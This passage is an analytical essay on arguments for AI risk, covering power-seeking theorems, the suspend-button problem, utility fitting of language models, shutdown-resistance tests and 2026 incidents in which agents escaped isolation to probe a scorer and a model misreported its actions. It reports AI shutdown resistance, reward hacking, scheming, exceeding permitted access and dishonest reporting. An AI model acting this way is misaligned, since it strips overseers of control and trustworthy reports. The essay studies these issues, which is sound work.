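Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2021 that coherence arguments imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, even if they prove nothing about where an agent ends up. If a system wastes resources by its own standards, both it and its developers have a reason to change it. The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument that advanced AI must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. He concluded in 2023 that the argument fails, but that we can learn something about how to model advanced systems from the way it fails.

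Grace's force seems real, but nobody has measured it. Its strength should depend on how much is lost through inconsistency. In Yudkowsky's coin game the loss is a cent or two, and people have kept such preferences for as long as anyone has studied them. In the hospital example the loss is four lives. An AI trained to earn money by trading would probably lose its inconsistencies about money quite fast, while its other inconsistencies might last. The force also doesn't determine which preferences an agent ends up with. The traveler can break the circle by giving up any one of three preferences, and coherence doesn't require preferring Berkeley to San Jose. Similarly, an AI could become more consistent in wanting to defer to people or to be rid of them.

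### The comparison with nuclear physics

The table sets expected-utility theory beside the physics that Bethe and Fermi used.

| | Nuclear physics in the 1940s | Expected-utility theory applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantities | Masses, cross sections, neutron counts | Utilities, which researchers can infer from choices if the choices are fairly consistent |
| Known range | Laboratory energies, with good reason to trust the theory at lower ones | Gambles offered to people, and programs with goals fixed in advance |
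| Forbidden outcomes | A fire that keeps spreading while it loses more energy than it gains | None, until someone specifies which outcomes the agent cares about |

Utility is more measurable than critics sometimes allow. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method turns choices into numbers, and repeating it with different gambles shows whether those numbers are consistent. Fermi's group made a similar check when they compared one small pile with another. But if the numbers are inconsistent, there is no utility to measure, whereas neutrons can still be counted even if the theory is wrong.

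The range over which the theory has been tested is a bigger problem. Experimenters have found that people's choices depart from it in reproducible ways, so a defender has to argue that these departures shrink as agents become more capable. Chess offers some support, because stronger programs make fewer moves that throw away a won game. But a chess program's goal comes from the rules and stays the same however strong it gets. For AI trained on many kinds of tasks, the departures might shrink in some areas and not in others. Applying expected utility to superintelligence means extrapolating upward in capability, from agents that do not fit the theory to agents that nobody has seen, whereas Bethe only had to extrapolate downward in energy.

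Shah's twitching robot explains the last row. Once someone specifies the outcomes, the theory does rule out some choices. An agent that cares only about the number of lives saved will not choose the transplant over the scanner and the monitor if it knows the figures. This could help developers check a system's goal, since persistent violations would show that it does not have the goal they supposed. But ruling out such choices falls far short of ruling out a safe superintelligence, which some pessimists would like the theory to do.

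### What became of MIRI's agenda

The agenda's clearest results were negative. One problem in MIRI's talk was how to give an agent a suspend button. Suppose a robot gets 1 unit of utility if it fills a cauldron and 1 unit if someone presses the button and it shuts down. If it has a 90 percent chance of filling the cauldron and a 99 percent chance of shutting down properly, it expects more utility when someone presses the button, so it will try to get the button pressed. If shutting down is worth only half a unit, it will try to stop anyone from pressing it.

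An obvious repair is to add a correction to the shutdown utility so that the two expected values are always equal. The robot then gains nothing by causing or preventing a press, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button connected. It behaves exactly as if the chance of a press were zero, so it might disconnect the button or build helpers that ignore it. MIRI's researchers tried other formulas and found faults in each. In 2016 Yudkowsky called the problem open.

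These results apply to any agent that fits the assumptions, and they show that a design that sounds safe can fail for reasons unrelated to its hardware. The assumption of complete preferences once looked like a formality, but Thornley's work suggests that it may be the source of the trouble and that designers might try to drop it. He has since proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. It is unsettled whether developers can train such an agent and keep it that way.

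In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, wrote that he was not convinced the agenda would help make real systems safe. He added that it had won few strong advocates among AI researchers, even those who took the risks seriously, and he saw more promise in AI that learns from people how to reason. The lack of support is not strong evidence against the theory, since machine learning experts had little reason to study it. But Dewey's view about methods has held up, because developers built today's most capable systems by training networks on human writing.

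In 2022, Issa Rice and David Manheim surveyed the reasons people had given for the agenda and found four. The work might produce useful results by accident, make researchers less confused, let developers specify precisely what they are building, or help people predict how AI systems will behave. They noted that these reasons rest on different and partly conflicting claims about where the danger lies. Only the last would make agent theory a substitute for physics. Beth's case in the dialogue rests mostly on reducing confusion, which a theory can do without predicting anything about a particular machine.

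By then, MIRI had moved much of its effort elsewhere. It began a more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, which Soares judged by the end of 2020 to have largely failed. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities because its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The following year it ended its support for the agent-foundations team. Comments under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) quote its explanation that the leadership had considered alternatives, including sponsoring the team as an independent group, before deciding to part ways. A commenter from MIRI's side added that the leaders did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he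 had been out of a job for a little over a month.

Even people close to the work disagree about its record. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That may be true, but shaping discussions is different from Soares and Fallenstein's goal of having the theory ready before anyone built a system that needed it.

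MIRI's decision does not refute the idea that a theory is necessary, since its leaders still hold that idea and only gave up on finishing in time. They now argue for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI until people understand it much better, which turns the warning claim into a policy. One commenter asked why an organization that wants more time for research would stop funding that research. Some of the former team and their supporters set up a network to continue the work, but it attracted only small grants, and most of the researchers had to apply for funding individually.

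## Theorems about power-seeking and what they prove

Expected-utility theory could not support premise 3 of the argument for danger, that a superintelligence will seek power and resources, because the theory doesn't specify what the agent wants. Some researchers have tried to address this by looking for means that would serve almost any goal. If such means exist, people can predict part of a superintelligence's behavior without knowing its goal.

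### The informal argument

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom published its best-known version in 2012. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal and if it gets more hardware. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has much the same reasons to keep running and acquire resources. Bostrom listed five means he expected many intelligent agents to pursue: self-preservation, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

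The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to get it, because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

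Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually care about several things at once. For example, he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. To predict a catastrophe, one has to claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't usually try to destroy every rival.

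### A robot with four possible endings

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. They used the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent by rewarding it. The model has a finite list of states, which are the situations the agent can be in. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number. An agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on collects a total of

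$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy makes the expected total as large as possible.

Suppose a robot in a hall can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it will stay forever in whichever room it enters. There are therefore four possible endings. We don't know the robot's reward function, so we draw the rewards for the four endings independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. If the robot is patient enough, only the ending matters, so the best policy leads to the ending with the highest reward. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown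 99 times in 100.

The result depends on how much weight the robot gives future reward. A robot that considers only the next step compares the off state with the corridor, and it is equally likely to prefer either if their rewards come from the same distribution.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average over many possible reward functions. In symbols,

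$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the total that an optimal policy collects from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over reward functions. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. If the rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

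The theorem doesn't require independent rewards. Any four different numbers, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these and a room gets it in the other 18, so most arrangements favor staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a relabeled copy of those available after another, then for every reward function, at least half of its rearrangements make the first action at least as good as the second. The theorem also restricts how the two sets of outcomes may overlap.

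The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, that the list of states is finite, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. It also requires an exact symmetry between the two sets of outcomes, which irregular randomness in the environment can prevent. "Most" means that every rearrangement of the reward function counts once, whether or not anyone would ever build an agent with that reward function. Turner and colleagues noted this last point and cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

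### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad objects that the theorem is about resisting shutdown, which matters if an AI is already trying to disempower humanity, but gives no reason to think an AI would try. In the theorem's technical sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, and it could use that power to help people or save whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

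One of their examples shows why resources are a harder case than shutdown. An agent can move to a state from which it can reach three endings, or to one from which it can reach only two of those three. The first move gives it more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But that move is a detour unless the extra ending is the best one, so it is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. An action that gives the agent more power is therefore not always optimal. Turner had already softened a claim on this subject in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he conceded that one link he had shown between the two ideas was "a bit tautological".

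A pessimist can answer that real resources open up far more than one new ending. If a detour added 98 endings to the two within easy reach, it would be worth taking 98 times in 100. This is a fair reply for an agent with a very open-ended goal and detours that take little effort. It is weaker for the AI fetching milk, since the milk is already within reach.

### Dropping the perfect agent

The assumption of optimal behavior was an obvious weakness, because trained AI systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced it with a much weaker one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if, whenever a setting makes it choose shutdown, swapping parts of the setting makes it choose to stay on. If there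 are $n$ such swaps and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown, and $n$ is 3 for the robot in the hall.

This covers a wide range of procedures, including one where a robot ignores its rewards, picks one of the four endings at random and goes there. That robot also avoids shutdown three times in four, although it has no goal. The result therefore depends on how many options lie in each direction, and we can't infer from it that an agent wants anything.

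The robot does have to be competent enough to reach the ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is notoriously hard for AI. DQN, an early learning program, never left the first room, so no choice of rewards could get it to another room. Go-Explore, a later program, can explore much of the game, so its designers could send it to many places by changing the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that power-seeking will become more common as a result.

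If this argument is right, it gives us a reason to expect risk to rise with capability. But developers who can retarget a system toward almost any outcome can also aim it at accepting shutdown. Counting how many settings lead to each outcome helps predict what the system will do only if nobody chooses the setting carefully, or if the people choosing it don't know what it will produce.

### Which things to count

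Turner and Tadepalli also describe a case in which the result depends on whether reward functions score actions or later outcomes. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* can start by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose every action except going down kills the player. If reward functions score actions, most of them favor dying, because four of the five actions are fatal. If they score later outcomes, most favor going down and surviving, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the outcome version more relevant, since an AI that can be aimed only at immediate actions would be less useful as well as less worrying. That seems right, but it is a judgment about AI systems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

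Thorstad, who had already raised five challenges to such results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), makes a related objection with a thought experiment. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among forever but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states in which the robot in the hall could settle, there are now 13 endings, only three of them rooms, so the chance that the best policy leads to a room falls from 75 percent to 23 percent. Defenders of the theorems must either accept that the danger is very easy to fix or reply that a clever agent would see all ten states as practically the same, which concedes that counting states is a poor way to predict behavior.

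The best reply is probably that useful AI systems will have goals about the outside world, and counting sheep doesn't affect it. Dreamland would then add no endings that the agent cares about. But this reply assumes something about which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require no such assumption.

Nineteenth-century physicists faced a similar problem when they explained the behavior of gases by counting arrangements of molecules and treating each as equally likely. When they counted a swap of two identical molecules as a new arrangement, they got wrong answers about mixing gases, so they changed the count. They used measurements to tell which count was right, but nobody has made comparable measurements for the goals of AI systems.

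### Random desires

Gallow grants the pessimist that a superintelligence will have desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He proves that if an agent makes a single choice between two options, neither option is more likely than the other, however strange they are.

This result shows how much the robot's three-in-four chance of staying on depends on its ability to choose a room. Suppose instead that staying on sends the robot to one of the three rooms at random. It must then compare the reward for shutdown with the average reward of the rooms. The two have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall above it as below, so the chance of staying on drops to one half.

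Where agents do make a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later, much as Turner and colleagues do. He imagines an agent that sees a different prize every day and can either wait or take the prize and end the game. With ten equally uncertain prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping the same desires, at least in many simple decisions. However, Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. When there are three or more options, Gallow finds a bias toward those that leave less to chance. This bias could favor shutdown, because a novel and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by staying on.

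An agent can be biased toward having more choices without being biased toward survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires will usually play at least once. Gallow concludes that the biases he found at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair".

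The roulette example is artificial, and Gallow accepts that the biases may give some reason to worry. His more useful finding is that even if an AI's desires are random, which many people would consider a pessimistic assumption, we can't conclude that it will cause a catastrophe without further facts about the choices it will face. An AI could have worse desires than random ones, for example if a company trained it specifically to compete for money or territory.

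### Rewards and trained networks

Turner now sharply criticizes how people use his theorem. The original paper is about agents that maximize a reward function, but developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and the resulting network need not pursue reward. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Even if we knew how likely developers were to use each reward function, we would still not know how likely training was to produce each goal.

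Turner and Tadepalli included this warning in a footnote. In a later forum comment, Turner went further and agreed with a critic who had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He still thought the theorems offered interesting insight into goals that a planning system represents internally. That possibility is reasonable to investigate, but it depends on trained systems having such goals and on researchers knowing how training selects them.

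Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* attacks a related argument, which holds that an AI is likely to scheme because so many different goals would lead it to. Scheming here means pretending to share its developers' aims until it can escape their control. Turner thinks this counting provides almost no evidence, and he quotes the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in support. Similar counting would predict that trained networks do badly on new examples, because far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than get both right. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples, so training does not pick at random from everything that fits. A commenter on the essay replied that the people who make the scheming argument never meant to count functions, but they still need some reason to think that their own way of counting matches what training does.

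The theorems also describe a collection of possible agents and don't predict what a particular agent will do. Elstner, a forum commenter, accepts this about Turner's work but points to an extension by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They consider only goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and show that the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This comes closer to predicting what a particular agent will do, but it still requires an assumption about which of the remaining goals the agent learned.

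Thorstad thinks such arguments fail because of that assumption. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Listing more crimes he could commit, such as blackmail and murder, increases the number of rearrangements of his values that favor crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligence to learn morality well enough to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. His point about counting is correct, but his optimism needs more support. A superintelligence would presumably understand what people value, but the dispute is over whether training would make it care.

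### Compared with a bounding argument

The theorem and the atmospheric ignition calculation are both meant to support a conclusion even though an important quantity is unknown. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed nearly the worst value for that quantity, whereas Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of the reward function and do not choose the worst case for either side. The chance of avoiding shutdown would be zero with the most favorable plausible rewards, which make shutdown the best ending, and one with the least favorable rewards.

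Equal counting isn't a best guess either. Turner and colleagues say that it is a sensible starting point in the absence of other information, but that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. The equal weights are mainly a convenience that makes a proof possible. There is nothing wrong with that in a first theory, and engineers have used cruder simplifications. But an engineer can often say whether a simplification makes a design look safer or more dangerous than it is. For the robot in the hall, the simplifications err in different directions:

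| Simplification | What may be different in practice | Likely effect on the chance of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All arrangements of rewards count equally | Developers reward the system for accepting shutdown | Lower |
| All arrangements of rewards count equally | Developers reward it for finishing long tasks, which it can do only while running | Higher |
| The agent behaves perfectly | It lacks the skill to prevent shutdown | Lower |
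| The agent controls which ending it gets | Other people and chance decide much of the outcome | Lower, toward one half |
| Each ending counts once | Someone describes the off state or the rooms in more detail | Either |

Nobody knows how large these effects are, so the true chance could be above or below three in four. More capable systems would presumably have more skill and control, which would weaken two of the reasons to expect a lower figure.

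A simple calculation shows which unknown matters most. Suppose developers have a probability $q$ of successfully making shutdown the robot's preferred ending whenever they ask for it, and its rewards are random if they fail. With $n$ rooms, the chance that it avoids shutdown is

$$(1-q)\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

If $q$ is 0.9, the chance is 7.5 percent with three rooms and about 10 percent with 999. Adding hundreds of rooms makes little difference, but lowering $q$ to zero raises the chance with 999 rooms to 99.9 percent. Even a chance of 7.5 or 10 percent would justify precautions, because an off switch that fails one time in ten is unreliable.

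The theorem is therefore most useful for linking two premises of the argument for danger. If training leaves an AI with more or less arbitrary goals, as premise 2 implies, and the AI is capable and has many options, then it will probably resist shutdown, which is part of premise 3. The theorem provides no evidence for premise 2, and nobody can calculate $q$ from it. For existing models, developers can estimate something like $q$ by telling a model to stop and counting how often it stops.

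## What tests and safety cases for current AI systems add

Researchers can count how often a model stops when told to, instead of making an assumption about its goals. Since 2025 they have made similar measurements by fitting utility functions to language models' choices, sorting models' mistakes into consistent and erratic ones, and investigating agents that went beyond their instructions. The conceptual argument for danger is older than these results, so researchers can use them to test its supporters' predictions.

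### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, which gave them the probability of each choice.

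They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, they divided the difference between the averages by a combined spread $s$:

$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s},\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2.$$

The model should prefer $x$ with a probability equal to the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average 92 percent of the time. The better such numbers predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are. The table lists the main results, with capability measured by a general-knowledge exam.

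| Question | Test | Trend in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Do preferences run in circles? | Random sets of three outcomes | Circles became rarer, below 1 percent in the largest |
| Do gambles fit expected utility? | Utility of a gamble against the average utility of its outcomes | The gap shrank |
| Do models value means for their ends? | 20 invented situations with two stages | Increasingly |
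| Do free-form answers match the utilities? | Questions such as which painting to save from a fire | More often, above 60 percent in the largest |
| Do models favor outcomes that give an AI power? | Correlation between utility and power | Moderate and flat for peaceful power, increasingly negative for coercive power |
| Do models accept changes to their values? | Utility of futures in which a preference has reversed | Less willingly |

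The result on circles shows a real regularity. If a model decided every comparison by coin flip, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a circle like that of the traveler between Berkeley and San Jose.

The result on gambles matters most for the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky. In 2021 Yudkowsky predicted that large networks would come to assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures and roughly multiply the two. He deserves some credit, because these models came closer to doing so as they became more capable. But a model could also learn this by imitating people, who usually write about outcomes in a fairly orderly way and know that a 50% chance of $100 is worth less than $100. The models' preferences also became more alike as capability increased, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from overlapping training text. Imitation easily explains this similarity, whereas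 coherence alone gives agents no reason to share preferences.

Another of their experiments counts more clearly against the ideal agent. They offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later. The answers of more capable models increasingly fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum $A$ after $t$ months is worth $A/(1+kt)$. Set $k$ at 0.1. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which is worth $958 to it. If both payments are a year further off, their values are $455 and $479, so it prefers the $1,150. When the year has passed it will change its mind, and a trader could charge it for switching both ways. People discount the future in much the same way, so this looks like imitation. (An agent unsure whether the money will ever arrive could produce a similar curve without being inconsistent.)

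The results on power and changed values bear on instrumental convergence. If more capable models valued power as a means to their ends, the correlation between utility and power should have risen with capability, but it didn't. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers train models to disclaim such wishes and some capable models still favored coercive power. More capable models also showed a greater dislike of having their values changed, which fits Omohundro and Bostrom's earlier prediction that agents will try to keep their goals. But small models answer more erratically, and noise pulls any correlation toward zero, so part of this trend may just reflect the greater coherence of larger models. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

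Critics doubt that the preferences are stable enough to count as preferences. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested leading models on questions about cultural values and found that the answers shifted considerably with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues address one such effect by averaging over the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" then looks indifferent, although it may not have considered the outcomes. They also report that GPT-4o's choices imply it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. It isn't obvious whether its actions would follow the implied preference or the denial.

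The forced choice also hides the gaps in preferences that Thornley considers important. A model that cannot rank law against music still has to give a letter, and if it picks at random, it looks indifferent. Researchers could tell a gap from indifference by raising the law salary slightly and seeing whether the model still picks at random.

### Consistent errors and erratic ones

If capable AI comes to resemble an ideal agent, its failures should look increasingly like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite, that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", with behavior that no single goal explains well. He later helped to test the idea. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

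$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time to 1 for a model that makes only erratic mistakes.

Researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more erratic and about as accurate as the shorter ones.

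Model size had mixed effects. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as erratic or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

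They therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence counts against a simple version of the coherence argument, in which more capable systems are always more consistent. It tells us less about whether a failure has a purpose, because the measure compares separate runs and doesn't track what happens within each one.

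The programming tasks show why. Suppose an agent passes a particular software test in a share $p$ of its runs. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. They sum to $1-p$, so error-incoherence, the variance's share of that sum, is $p$. An agent that fails one run in ten by accident scores 0.9. An agent that does nine runs properly and fails the tenth because it used that run to carry out a careful theft also scores 0.9.

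Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their experiments, which used tasks whose targets they believe were well specified. They worry that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. Premise 2 of the argument for danger concerns that situation, so the experiments leave it mostly untested. The models also date from 2025, and newer agents work for much longer without help. The findings suggest that longer work should make failures more erratic, which would be an obstacle to any takeover that required thousands of steps. An agent that checks its own work might overcome this. Averaging 32 answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about a thirty-second of its original size and left the bias unchanged, but an agent can't average over actions that it can't undo.

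Both studies could be right about the same model. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many one-letter answers, and an average can be orderly even when the individual answers vary. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected and let it answer in its own words, and its response was different nearly every time.

### Shutdown tests and the incidents of 2026

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown to finish a simple task. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted resistance to shutdown well before such models existed, though they did not say how often it would happen or in which systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous about whether the task or the shutdown took priority. When they clarified that the shutdown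 took priority, the interference stopped in the models they examined. Palisade later found that some models interfered even under explicit instructions, at rates that depended a good deal on the wording.

The original argument for instrumental convergence is about machines that only pursue their task, although some people find it reassuring that a model "only wanted to finish its task". The imaginary machine that calculates digits of pi has no fear of death and keeps running only to calculate more of them. The more innocent explanation is that the model was trying to follow its instructions and misjudged which one mattered more. The influence of wording favors that explanation for most of the models, because an agent with a fixed goal of its own would have little reason to care how someone phrased the order, unless it could tell from the phrasing that someone was watching.

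In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents with reduced safeguards. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

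A supporter of instrumental convergence can point out that the agents, while pursuing a narrow aim, gained access, information and allies that nobody had given them. The other explanation is that they were following a habit learned in training. Training rewards a model for high scores, so the model benefits from finding out what the scorer checks, and a test of hacking skill encourages hacking. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described this behavior, which AI researchers call reward hacking, as a safety problem in 2016. Both explanations therefore rest on predictions made in advance, but METR's finding fits the second one better. One would expect systems that learned from scorers to focus on scorers, whereas agents with many different goals would have less reason to share that focus.

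This gives little reason for optimism. The agents apparently prioritized the score over staying within bounds, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted. The incident is therefore better evidence for premise 2, that training produces goals its designers did not intend, than for a general drive toward power.

Other models overstepped less dramatically. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. It failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had not covered, so the company paused access and wrote new tests. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor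 about what it had done. The model also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks would be expected to push ahead, so this behavior does not require a desire for power either. Barnett and colleagues found that earlier models became safer with each version, but Astra got worse, which counts against expecting that trend to continue. However, OpenAI found the problem in testing while it could still withhold the model, which is how gradual improvement is supposed to work.

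### What scaling laws predict

AI does have something close to a validated theory, but it concerns a different quantity. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as models grow:

$$L(N)\propto N^{-\alpha},$$

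where $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the network. They put $\alpha$ at about 0.076, so a model ten times as large has about 16 percent less loss. As Hägele and colleagues note, similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power.

Scaling laws have passed real tests. OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measurable quantity, in advance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But these laws are curves fitted to data rather than explanations, much as people knew how the pressure of a gas changes with its volume long before they had a good theory of heat.

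Some theorists have begun to offer explanations. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan argued that $\alpha$ should be about $4/d$, where $d$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data can vary. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how training settings should change as a network gets wider. They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters, used them to train one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. This is about as close as AI has come to Fermi's use of small piles, but it carried over only a method for training efficiently.

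Loss reveals little about a model's goals, because it is an average over all kinds of text and very few words bear on something like accepting shutdown. Suppose one word in a million does (an invented figure), and two models differ only in the probability they give the cooperative word there, 99 percent for one and 1 percent for the other. Their losses on that word are 0.01 and 4.6, so their overall losses differ by less than 0.000005. Nobody can predict a model's loss that precisely. A good predictor of text must also be able to continue both a tyrant's speech and a nurse's notes. Whether it acts like the tyrant or the nurse depends largely on later training, which these laws do not describe.

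OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, suggests safety rules with capability thresholds based partly on a version of this number called perplexity, which is $e^L$. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures.

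OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor them. It does not claim that perplexity measures safety. Separating capability from safety in this way is sensible, since a company can use a capability measure to decide when to examine a model's behavior more closely. But OpenAI has no law relating alignment in a small model to alignment in a large one. In August 2026, it held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.

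### Safety cases

People who reject forecasts of catastrophe because no tested theory supports them should hold claims that AI is safe to the same standard. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* says that companies in aviation and nuclear power support their safety claims with safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible.

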